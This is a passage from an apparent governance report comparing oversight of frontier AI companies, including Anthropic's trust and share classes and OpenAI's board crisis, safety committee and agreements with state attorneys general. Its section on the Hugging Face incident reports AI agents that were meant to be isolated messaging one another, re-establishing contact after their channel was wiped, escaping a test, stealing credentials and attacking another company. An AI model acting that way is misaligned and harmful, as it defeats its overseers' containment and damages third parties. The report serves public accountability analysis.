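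An override isn't necessarily a defect. Fortune described a paper arguing that Anthropic's structure is better than OpenAI's, in which a nonprofit controls the company, and that the key difference is the "kill switch" held by Anthropic's investors. Trustees can be foolish or stubborn, and people will hesitate to invest in a company that a handful of unaccountable outsiders could ruin. But investors would be most tempted to use the switch when the trust was doing its job and costing them money. Much therefore depends on how large a majority the override requires and how many separate people have to agree.

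### Five kinds of share

Anthropic changed its voting rights again when it listed on Nasdaq in November 2026. The table follows Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the draft prospectus it filed on 26 October, but the numbers of directors come from Zinner's account of the final version.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | General matters, with 49.9% of the vote | Yes |
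| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Stockholders elect the other three directors and decide most stockholder proposals in the general vote, so the founders control both if they agree among themselves. Issuing more Class A stock does not dilute their 50.1%. Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, so the founders' actual share of the vote is higher. Lichtenberg notes that they could give away 98% of their stock and still control the general vote.

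If most of the founders cannot agree, the Class F share follows the Class A vote. The Class F share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained at the company for 90 days. According to KSL, the board would then split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, so new owners could not replace all the directors at once. Class T has no expiry date, so in theory the trust will matter more as the founders leave.

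However, Zinner reports that filling one of the trust's four seats requires additional approval. An outsider should find out who gives that approval, because if they withheld it and the seat stayed empty, the trust would lose its majority and be back to three directors out of six.

The trust also has only indirect power over management. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), Anthropic states in its draft prospectus that the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. Suppose the trustees learned that Anthropic was about to release a model they thought dangerous. They could advise against it. If management went ahead, the trustees would have to persuade the directors they had elected to intervene, or replace them, and those directors would then have to overrule or dismiss the chief executive. This could take weeks, too long to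 stop a release that can happen in an afternoon. Stokel-Walker reports that the prospectus does not make clear who has the final say on releasing such a model.

The earlier charter helped the trust somewhat here by requiring Anthropic to notify it before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Anyone checking the listed company's charter should look for the same clause.

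### Can founders and employees overrule the trust?

Mowshowitz concluded from the draft prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust is a much weaker constraint than "elects a majority of the board" suggests, because the founders it is supposed to check could remove its powers with their employees' help.

Several accounts are consistent with his reading. Popular AI says the employees' Class E shares carry votes on specified protections. A month before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) relayed a report that employees would have "tie-breaker votes" on some issues. According to KSL, Anthropic planned for the possibility of Class T stock going away, to "preserve long-term flexibility". These accounts don't establish which votes are needed to change the trust, or whether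 the trust itself must agree.

The founders' 50.1% counts only in the general vote. Under Delaware's ordinary rules, directors must propose a charter amendment before stockholders can vote on it, and a class of shares gets its own vote on any amendment that would harm its special rights. The trust could therefore block a hostile amendment either through its directors or with its Class T share. Mowshowitz can be right only if Anthropic has a special procedure that avoids both obstacles, such as a clause that converts Class T into ordinary stock when certain other holders approve.

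The next table shows who would hold the power under different versions of such a clause. These versions are hypothetical, not Anthropic's actual rules.

| If changing the trust needed... | Then the power would lie with... |
|---|---|
| A simple majority of the general vote | The founders alone |
| Majorities of the general vote and of Class E | The founders and employees together |
| 75% of the general vote | The founders plus about half of the Class A votes |
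| 85% of the general vote | The founders plus about 70% of the Class A votes |
| Any of these, plus the trust's consent | Nobody, unless the trust agreed |

To meet the 75% rule, the founders would need another 24.9 percentage points, just under half of the 49.9 that Class A holds. Their own Class A shares would supply part of that.

Mowshowitz's claim is consistent with the rule requiring majorities of both the general vote and Class E, but it should count as unconfirmed until someone checks it against the amendment clauses in the final charter and the trust agreement. Stokel-Walker says changing the structure takes substantial agreement from a variety of parties. That seems to rule out a change by the founders alone, but not by the founders and their staff together.

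Such a rule would still have some value. Many of Anthropic's employees joined because of its safety promises, and some would resist an attempt to weaken the trust. But they also own stock, and they may trust the founders more than they trust four outsiders they rarely meet. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, the employees revolted in support of him.

### What benefit status adds

Anthropic's directors must weigh profit against the company's public benefit, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good. Directors of an ordinary company can usually spend money on safety too, because courts rarely second-guess a decision that might help the business in the long run. Being a benefit corporation matters when directors can't justify a decision that way. In 2010 a Delaware court ruled against the controlling stockholders of Craigslist, the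 classified advertising site, who had openly defended a community mission at the expense of stockholder value. Directors of a benefit corporation could defend a decision on those grounds. They also don't have to sell the company to the highest bidder if that bidder would wreck its mission.

The balancing duty is easy to satisfy. A decision must be informed, disinterested and one that some person of sound judgment would approve. A board that discussed a model's risks for an hour, wrote down its reasons and released the model anyway would almost certainly meet that standard. The company must report to stockholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but unless its charter requires more, it does not have to publish the report or use anyone else's criteria.

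Only stockholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance competing interests. Customers, neighbours of a data centre and people whom a model might harm cannot, even though the directors are supposed to consider them. Under section 367 of Delaware's corporation law, the stockholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%.

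The listing made an enormous difference to that threshold. In May 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, so 2% of it was worth about $19 billion, and only a few very large holders could have sued. At the offer price of $83 a share, the $2 million test works out as follows:

$2,000,000 ÷ $83 ≈ 24,100 shares

The threshold was about 22,500 shares, worth about $2 million at the closing price of $88.91 on 20 November. A small pension fund could meet it, and so could a group of early employees who pooled their stock. An advocacy group could look for such shareholders and offer to pay their lawyers.

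They would probably lose because the standard is so lenient, though the company might have to hand over revealing documents first. A stockholder who thought Anthropic had held back a profitable model for too long could also sue under the same section, arguing that the directors had given too little weight to stockholders' financial interests. This kind of suit may be more likely, since more people buy shares for the returns than for the mission.

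A company can also give up its benefit status. Since 2020, Delaware law has required only a board proposal and a simple majority of votes to do this, unless the company's charter requires more. Anthropic's founders could supply the stockholder majority alone, so the trust's directors may be the main obstacle. This makes benefit status safer at Anthropic than at a benefit corporation whose founders control the whole board.

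### Alphabet, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary Delaware corporation with no public benefit purpose in its charter. Alphabet's *Certificate of Incorporation* (2022) gives Class A shares one vote each, Class B shares ten and Class C shares none. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own most of the Class B stock and together held slightly more than half of the votes in 2025, so they can elect the whole board if they agree.

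DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014 and then spent years negotiating for more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that one idea was a legal structure like those nonprofit groups use, because the founders thought no single corporation should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google ended the talks that year. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group, which tied the laboratory more closely to the company.

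The attempt is fairly good evidence that DeepMind's leaders meant what they said about independence, since they pursued it in private for years and had little publicity to gain. But their intentions counted for little after they sold the company, because they had no share class or board seats that would let them insist. No independent body protected the limit on military work that Hassabis reportedly obtained in 2014 either, and Google dropped its public version of that limit in 2025.

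Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares with ten votes each. These gave him about 61% of the votes in 2025, so outside stockholders cannot outvote him. Meta has no equivalent of Anthropic's trust above its board. Its Oversight Board reviews decisions about content on Meta's platforms, not the development of AI models. The courts also offer outside stockholders little help. In 2024 a Delaware court dismissed a claim that Meta's directors should have considered the harm that the company's conduct did to its stockholders' other investments, ruling that the directors' duty was to Meta's own value.

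xAI began in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada. CNBC reported in August 2025 that it had ended this status by May 2024, at a time when Elon Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its public mission. xAI made no announcement, and outsiders found out from state records more than a year later. SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, now owns xAI, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* mentions. Anyone who wants to know who can overrule xAI's managers must now read SpaceX's documents.

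| Company | Legal form | Who controls the general vote | Independent body that elects directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Benefit corporation | Seven co-founders | The trust, for four seats out of seven |
| Alphabet | Ordinary corporation | Page and Brin | None |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation | Zuckerberg | None |
| xAI | Benefit corporation until 2024, now part of SpaceX | Musk, through SpaceX | None known |

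xAI's case is a warning about relying on legal form. Its benefit status cost Musk nothing to adopt and apparently very little to drop. An outsider who checked the state's register once a year would have caught the change, and this is a cheap habit to adopt for every company with such a status.

### Votes and money

*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares the structures of Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, published it on the day Anthropic's shares began trading. Lévesque found that the structures differ but that the companies "all ultimately move to the beat of the market" and resolve every tension in favour of financial interest. She attributes this mainly to the cost of AI, because a company that must keep raising money has to keep its funders happy, whatever its charter requires.

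Anthropic's finances partly support her. Zinner puts its contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. The listing and a private share sale raised about $117 billion after costs. That more than covers the first year of commitments, so Anthropic could survive a few months of lost sales, but it is only 13% of the total. Its leaders have signed contracts that make sense only if revenue keeps growing very quickly.

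Investors without votes can have other kinds of leverage, which a reader who looked only at the share classes would miss. In the private sale, Anthropic sold non-voting shares to seven companies, five of which already supplied it with chips or computing capacity. Their contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it fails to pay its rent. Zinner adds that the existence of these rights does not show that a supplier has used them to apply pressure.

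Lévesque's conclusion is nevertheless too sweeping, because it covers every tension and Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is a counterexample. But the refusal doesn't show that Anthropic's structure was responsible. The threat came from the government, not from stockholders, and the founders might have made the same choice in an ordinary company.

The November pause is a better test of insulation from investors, because it began eleven days after Anthropic's shares started trading, a bad time to disappoint new stockholders. If Anthropic had one vote per share, a large fund could have threatened to replace the directors, but under its actual charter such a fund has no realistic way to do that. The case that insulation matters will be much stronger if the share price falls and the founders still keep to the pause.

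But insulation from investors protects founders whatever they want to do. Zuckerberg is at least as safe from his investors as Amodei is, and Meta scores worse than Anthropic on most of the safety scorecards. Founder control is also common, and founders have selfish reasons to want it. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. An insincere founder would want the Class F share as much as a sincere one, so outsiders can learn almost nothing from it about what Anthropic's founders intend.

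Two other parts of the arrangement are more informative. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic stock, worth about $16 billion apiece at the offer price, which would weaken their financial motive if they carry it out. They also let an outside body elect most of the board. Few founders do this, and an insincere one would have more reason to avoid it. But if the terms of the override let the founders and their employees cancel the trust's powers whenever they like, the founders gave up much less than it appears and deserve less credit. The trust's directors are not publicly known to have ever outvoted the founders, so the documents are still the only evidence of what would happen if they tried.

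## Testing whether an oversight board uses its powers: OpenAI's nonprofit

In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and agreed within five days to take him back. No other oversight body at a frontier AI company has publicly taken such strong action against the person running the company. Two years later the attorneys general of California and Delaware made OpenAI accept new conditions on how the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would oversee the business. OpenAI's history therefore provides evidence about what happens when overseers act, which Anthropic's trust does not yet provide.

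A legal power constrains leaders only if the people who hold it find out what is going on, have staff to help them understand it, don't depend on the people they oversee, and can withstand the reaction when they use it. OpenAI's board had trouble meeting each of these conditions in 2023.

### Five days in November 2023

Since 2019, OpenAI had run its business through a for-profit company that its nonprofit board controlled. The directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most valuable work as well as people) benefits all of humanity. Investors had no vote, and Microsoft had no seat on the board despite having committed about $13 billion.

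Three of the board's six members worked at OpenAI: Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The outside members were Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Any four members could dismiss the chief executive, and Sutskever joined the three outside members to provide the fourth vote.

The board told Altman he was fired on a video call at noon in San Francisco on Friday 17 November, and minutes later removed Brockman as chair. It said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", and named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. Microsoft reportedly learned of the decision about a minute before the public did. Brockman resigned that day, and three senior researchers then resigned too.

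On Saturday the staff wanted to know what Altman had done, and the directors gave them no details. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told employees in a memo that the board had fired Altman over a breakdown in communication, not over malfeasance or the company's financial, safety or security practices. Investors began pressing for Altman's return.

Altman came back to the office on Sunday to negotiate, but the talks failed. Murati had sided with him, so the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Shortly before midnight Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

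By the end of Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join Altman and Brockman at Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. According to the letter, Microsoft had promised jobs for everyone. Sutskever, the only remaining director who worked at OpenAI, signed it and wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. The three outside directors still had a majority, because Altman and Brockman had left the board on Friday.

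The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday 21 November. Altman returned as chief executive, while Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. In exchange for the old directors' agreement, Altman and Brockman gave up their board seats for the time being, and Altman agreed to an investigation of his conduct.

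### The board's reasons, and why it lost

Toner gave her reasons in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said that the directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She also accused him of lying to other directors to push her off the board after she published a paper he disliked. That paper, CSET's *Decoding Intentions* brief on costly signals, had compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. She said the directors acted in secret because they expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine them if he found out.

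OpenAI's new board disagreed. It hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate and published a summary of the findings in March 2024. The firm attributed Altman's removal to a loss of trust between him and the old board, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It concluded that the directors had acted within their authority, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal." Altman then rejoined the board.

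These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A board that can't rely on what the chief executive tells it about safety will struggle to oversee safety, even if no particular product worries it. Both sides also had an interest in how the events were described, because Toner had lost her seat and the directors who commissioned the review had taken over from her. OpenAI never published the full report, so outsiders can't check how WilmerHale weighed the evidence.

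The directors lost because they couldn't stop OpenAI's employees from leaving. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and had rights to use its technology. Once Microsoft offered to hire everyone, employees could threaten to quit without risking much. They also had money at stake. Investors were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale might have collapsed without Altman. By Monday the board could uphold its decision only by losing nearly everyone who did OpenAI's work, and those people would then have continued it under Altman at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority.

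No court overturned the dismissal, and no investor used a contract clause to reverse it. Someone who read OpenAI's legal documents that October would have learned that the board could fire Altman, but not that it would be unable to keep him out.

Part of the failure was avoidable. The directors had no lasting successor ready, had not prepared Microsoft, and gave the staff almost no reasons to weigh against their loyalty to Altman. A better organised board might have prevailed, and one case does not prove that boards cannot dismiss popular founders. Still, Toner and McCauley concluded in The Economist in 2024 that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". An outsider assessing any board that can dismiss a company's leader should ask where the employees could go, what they would lose if the leader left, and who supplies the computing power.

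### What OpenAI agreed to in October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control and turn it into an ordinary charity with a stake in the business. The two attorneys general, who supervise charities in their states, objected, and OpenAI dropped the plan in May 2025. Under the deal the attorneys general accepted that October, the business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit Foundation kept control of it and holds about a quarter of its stock.

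OpenAI's promises to California are in the state Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a six-page document dated 27 October. Its main provisions, apart from the directors' duty on safety, are as follows.

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed | Limit in the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments | Only the Foundation's board appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them | Applies while the Foundation holds its special Class N shares, which its board may choose to give up |
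| Halting a release | The Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or stop a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it | A 2024 board resolution and a separate contract, both unpublished, contain the details |
| Committee chair | The chair does not sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings | The chair receives what the company's directors receive, plus nothing they haven't been given |
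| Resources | The company provides the staff and technology that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge | Someone at the Foundation has to ask |
| Notice | The Foundation tells the attorney general 21 days before consenting to a change of control, a new mission, weaker Class N rights or a headquarters outside California | The attorney general gets a warning, not a veto |
| Reports | The company publishes a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year | No required contents and no date for the first one |

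In most decisions, OpenAI's directors may balance the mission against stockholders' interests, as Anthropic's directors do. On safety and security issues, the company's charter must require them to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". As written, this rule is stricter than any that binds Anthropic's board.

The duty has two weaknesses. Somebody has to judge which decisions count as safety and security issues, and OpenAI has not published how it does this. One director might see a launch date as a safety question, while another sees it as a commercial one. Not For Private Gain also regretted, in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), that the duty does not explicitly cover other areas where money and mission conflict, such as lobbying.

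The duty also forbids a motive without forbidding any particular decision. A director who may not consider profit can still argue that humanity will be better off if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful rivals, and that it must therefore release a model now. Anthropic made the same kind of argument when it withdrew its promise to pause. A director who sincerely believes this argument could vote for almost any release and still comply with the duty.

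Critics have also objected to a change in how OpenAI words its mission. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reported that the company had dropped the word "safely". The directors are bound by the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which OpenAI agreed to leave unchanged, so the new wording matters less to their duty than it may appear to. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), which announced Delaware's own version of the deal, described the mission as including "the safe development and distribution" of the technology.

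### Who could undo the committee's decisions

The board formed the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member. He left it that September, when Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. Under the 2025 agreement, the committee belongs to the Foundation, not the company. The agreement also requires the two to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over what the company does about safety and security.

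Stockholders have no direct way to remove Kolter, because he isn't a director of the company. They can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of them in any twelve months, according to Not For Private Gain's analysis of the company's filings. Even removing a director would be hard. If votes follow ownership and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, holders of about 90% of the remaining shares would have to vote for it. The Foundation would then fill the vacancy.

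His fellow directors at the Foundation are a more realistic threat. They choose the committee's members, and nothing in the agreement protects a member who annoys them. They could not abolish the committee's power to halt releases, because OpenAI promised that the committee would "continue to have" that power, and neither side can end the agreement alone. They could make smaller changes to its authority after notifying the attorney general, with no minimum notice period. The easiest way to weaken the committee would be to appoint members who were unlikely to use its powers.

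Delaying a model would probably provoke a milder reaction than the one that defeated the old board. Employees are less likely to resign over a delay than over the loss of their chief executive, and directors who gave in to a revolt would now have to explain themselves to two attorneys general. But the employees still own stock, and competitors would still hire them. If the committee stopped an important model for a year rather than a few weeks, Kolter could face much the same pressure as Toner did.

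### Who can enforce the agreements

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can take a dispute over the agreement to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. The agreement gives employees, customers and the public no right to enforce it. If they think OpenAI has broken a promise, they can only try to persuade one of the two officials to act.

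Both officials can also supervise the Foundation's directors under ordinary charity law. According to Not For Private Gain, this means they could step in if the directors kept someone on the company's board who was undermining the mission, or if the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. This is an improvement on an ordinary company, where only stockholders can sue, but the remedy is slow and no court has tested it on a decision about an AI model.

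The attorneys general need information too. OpenAI agreed to make members of a Foundation committee available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and to make senior company staff available every quarter. Bonta can hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but only to review the structural changes that require 21 days' notice. If his office wants specialists to assess whether a model is dangerous, it has to find the money elsewhere.

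California also wanted things from OpenAI unrelated to safety. The agreement begins with several paragraphs on jobs and investment, and its first promise is to keep OpenAI's headquarters in the state. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists that promise alongside the one to put safety first. A company that a state wants to keep has some leverage over the official who enforces the company's promises, though Bonta's later conduct suggests that this leverage had little effect.

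### Two delays and no pushback

The best evidence that the committee is active comes from Kolter, who testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. He said "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". He also said that on many other occasions the committee had asked for more information before its final review, which had delayed a model too. He said nobody had pushed back.

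Sworn testimony deserves more weight than a company blog post, since lying under oath is a crime and Musk's lawyers had a strong reason to look for contradictions. The committee evidently reviews models before release, and managers have waited for its reviews. Kolter's account of informal delays is perhaps the most encouraging evidence, because a committee that approved every model automatically would have no reason to keep asking for data.

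The absence of pushback is harder to interpret. Managers may respect the committee, or they may have had little reason to object because the delays were short or they had their own doubts about the models. Not For Private Gain notes that the public does not know when or why the committee used its powers. Outsiders also can't tell how much the delays hurt OpenAI without knowing how long they lasted. A committee shows that it can constrain managers only when it stops something they badly wanted to do, and neither delay is known to have done that.

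The table below shows how Not For Private Gain rated several of OpenAI's commitments in September 2026, with later events added. The ratings come from lawyers and advocates at two groups that campaigned against the restructuring, Encode AI and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. No regulator or court has issued an equivalent assessment.

| Commitment | Campaigners' rating | What outsiders can establish |
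|---|---|---|
| The committee can halt releases | Compliant | Kolter testified about the delays |
| The committee has a contractual approval right | Presumed compliant | OpenAI has not published the contract |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety | Potentially noncompliant | The clause is in the charter, but the directors' reasoning is private |
| The company gives the Foundation staff and resources | Potentially noncompliant | The Foundation has no publicly known oversight staff |
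| Most of the company's directors are independent | Potentially noncompliant | Altman is the only manager on the board, but several directors have business ties to OpenAI |
| A second director sits only on the Foundation's board | To be determined | Paul Christiano joined on 9 September |
| The company publishes an annual report | To be determined | None is known to have appeared by early December |

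"Presumed compliant" means only that the campaigners saw no sign of a breach. They gave that rating to eight promises, including the meetings with Bonta's office and annual training for directors on their duties. OpenAI could have broken most of these promises without the public noticing.

### Staff and independence

Kolter and the other committee members are part-time directors with other jobs, and they have to judge models that thousands of people build. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone at the Foundation works full-time on overseeing the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, mostly to give away money. As of September it had no chief executive. Its website presents its grant programmes as how it advances the mission.

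Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the company and the nonprofit, testified that the company "does AI research and ensures safety", and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". The campaigners found this alarming. He was answering a question about whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, so his testimony doesn't prove he has forgotten that it also oversees the company. But someone who thought of the nonprofit mainly as an overseer would probably have mentioned oversight.

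The critical website *OpenAI Report Card* goes further and argues that the agreement requires the Foundation to staff the committee properly. The text doesn't quite support that. It obliges the company to provide what the Foundation reasonably needs, and if they disagree about the amount, the Foundation's board decides. If the committee lacks staff, the Foundation's directors could ask the company for more, and either they haven't asked or they haven't told anyone. The Foundation can also afford to hire its own staff. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) gives the value of its holdings at the end of 2025, and fifty analysts at a million dollars each would cost 0.03% of that every year. Hiring analysts would be better than borrowing them from the company, because borrowed analysts would be reviewing their own employer.

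Those holdings also give the Foundation a reason to want OpenAI to grow quickly. The Foundation receives more stock if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this incentive could bias the committee's decisions. The concern is reasonable, although the money would go to charity, not to the directors.

The overlap between the boards is a more direct problem. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. As overseers, they are supposed to put the mission first when judging decisions they helped make as company directors. Only Kolter and Christiano are free of this conflict, and the other nine could outvote them by voting together.

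Christiano is a strong appointment. He is a well-known AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, so he would know what to ask for. *OpenAI Report Card* complains that OpenAI did the bare minimum "at the last minute" and treats the timing as public relations. He joined about seven weeks before the deadline, which is not the last minute, though it was also seven weeks after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked another company. The complaint about the bare minimum is fairer, because in July OpenAI had added two other directors to both boards, the bank executives David Vélez and Robin Vince, whose companies are OpenAI customers.

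OpenAI says in *Built to benefit everyone* that the Foundation controls the business and that this keeps the mission at the centre. This is correct as a description of the legal structure, but OpenAI has not published anything that shows the nine people on both boards effectively controlling themselves, such as a vote in which the Foundation's board rejected something the company's board wanted.

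### The missing annual report

The company's first annual report could have answered some of these questions. If the year runs from the restructuring, OpenAI should have published it by 28 October 2026. Not For Private Gain found no report in September, and there was still no public sign of one in early December. The agreement sets no exact date, so OpenAI might argue that it has until the end of the calendar year. EconoTimes published figures on the Foundation's wealth on 4 December, but these don't replace the promised report, which has to come from the company and cover its progress towards the mission.

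A report could comply with the agreement and reveal very little. Ebrahim (2026), a Tufts University scholar, points out that the board decides what to include. The campaigners have asked how OpenAI defines a safety and security decision, when and why the committee delayed models, how many people support its work, and whether its rights would survive a stock-market listing. An outsider could check whatever OpenAI publishes against these questions. A report with pages on medical grants and one paragraph on the committee would suggest that the Foundation's directors see it much as Taylor described it.

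### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents (programs that use AI models to carry out tasks with little human direction) escaped from an OpenAI cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face. The incident was the hardest test so far of the arrangements the attorneys general had negotiated nine months earlier. The timeline below relies mainly on Not For Private Gain's summary of disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face.

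- On 12 May agents that were meant to be isolated from one another began exchanging messages. An OpenAI team noticed something that month but did not understand its significance.
- On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to the test. They advised that stopping it "was not required".
- On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it, and wiped the agents' message board in the process without meaning to.
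- On 7 July OpenAI resumed the tests. The agents soon found another way to communicate.
- Over a weekend shortly afterwards, about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days.
- On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed the attack, which it had reported to the police.
- On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.
- On 26 August it published a technical report.

The agents copied private code and stole internal credentials. Hugging Face said they also gained access to five customer datasets, but it found no other effect on what its customers use, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI acknowledged that its chain-of-thought monitors had not been running on these tests.

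Some employees had seen warning signs for two months. One admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while". It is less clear how far up the company this information went. The people who decided on 27 June not to stop the test may have been junior staff handling one alert among many, or following a policy that senior managers had approved. OpenAI says it only realised it had lost control after Hugging Face was attacked. If so, its leaders didn't conceal the attack while it was happening, but nobody had put the earlier signs together.

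Public information doesn't show what, if anything, the Safety and Security Committee knew before 21 July. OpenAI has said the committee would oversee the investigation. That oversight is appropriate, but it began after the damage. It is also unclear what part the committee played when OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model in August.

The agreement's wording helps explain how the committee could have missed it. The committee's clearest power is to halt a release, and nobody was releasing these models. It also oversees safety practices during development, but managers have no obvious moment to ask for its approval during a test that has been running since spring, as they do before a release. Kolter's right to information has a similar gap. He is entitled to see what the company's board sees, so if managers didn't tell the directors about the message board or the crashed server, they didn't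 have to tell him. A committee with its own technical staff and direct access to incident records would not depend on managers to notice what mattered.

Not For Private Gain argues that the incident raises doubts about whether the company is considering only the mission in its safety decisions, and rates that promise as potentially broken. The evidence for this is weak, because the duty binds directors, and employees far below them seem to have made the decisions in May and June. Even if a director had approved the test, the reason might have been poor judgment rather than a wish to please stockholders. The campaigners have a stronger argument when they say that part-time directors without staff are badly placed to oversee a company where such incidents happen.

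OpenAI replied to its critics by promising stricter isolation and monitoring of its tests, and said the incident had not affected its customers' data or its services. After California sued in November over the attack, OpenAI argued that the state was targeting a problem faced by "every major AI lab" (*California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, The Straits Times, 2026). This is partly true, because Anthropic and Meta have also had models gain unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, though the campaigners consider OpenAI's case the most serious. OpenAI's argument doesn't explain why it resumed the tests on 7 July, three days after they had crashed a server.

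California sued the Foundation as well as the company. California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety and broke its own internal policies. It also states that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, the company had publicly disclosed 27 of these incidents. OpenAI can contest these allegations. The suit relies on California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, so a court could decide it without ruling on whether OpenAI kept the 2025 agreement.

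Bonta also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling by answering subpoenas with little more than public material and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI had promised his office regular meetings and "timely information about its operations" thirteen months earlier. If the accusation is accurate, those meetings did not give the attorney general what he needed, even though he had more power over OpenAI than any other outsider. The committee's minutes from May to July, which OpenAI has not published, would show whether the committee got more information than he did, and whether anyone told Kolter about the agents' messages before the attack.

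## Learning from employees: whistleblower channels, resignations and dismissals

Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Twenty House Democrats, citing The New York Times, described this exchange in a letter to Sam Altman on 29 October 2026. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Democrats also complained that OpenAI had left the warnings out of its answer to an earlier letter in August. The story reached the public through a newspaper and then through politicians of one party, so it deserves some caution.

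If it is accurate, an outsider reading OpenAI's August answer could not have known that anything was missing, but the two employees could. Directors mostly learn what managers choose to tell them, and assessors and regulators have to know what to ask for. Employees are often the only people who can compare what leaders say in private with what they say in public. Their testimony also has limits, because most see a small part of the company, some leave angry, and those who stay usually own its stock.

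### How far a concern can travel

An employee can take a concern to a manager or a hotline, then to the board, a regulator or legislator, and finally the press. The personal risk generally rises at each step. The table covers the United States. SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, has been in force since January 2026.

| Who hears the concern | What protects the employee | What deters a report |
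|---|---|---|
| A manager or the company's hotline | Company policy, and SB 53 for some safety staff | Managers decide on pay and promotion, and in a small team they can often guess who wrote an anonymous report |
| The board or its safety committee | Much the same | Directors may rely on the executives whom the report criticises |
| A regulator or a member of Congress | Laws against retaliation, though most cover only reports of lawbreaking | Confidentiality terms, legal fees and a long wait for any remedy |
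| The press or the public | Very little | Dismissal, a lawsuit, and damage to a career in a small industry |

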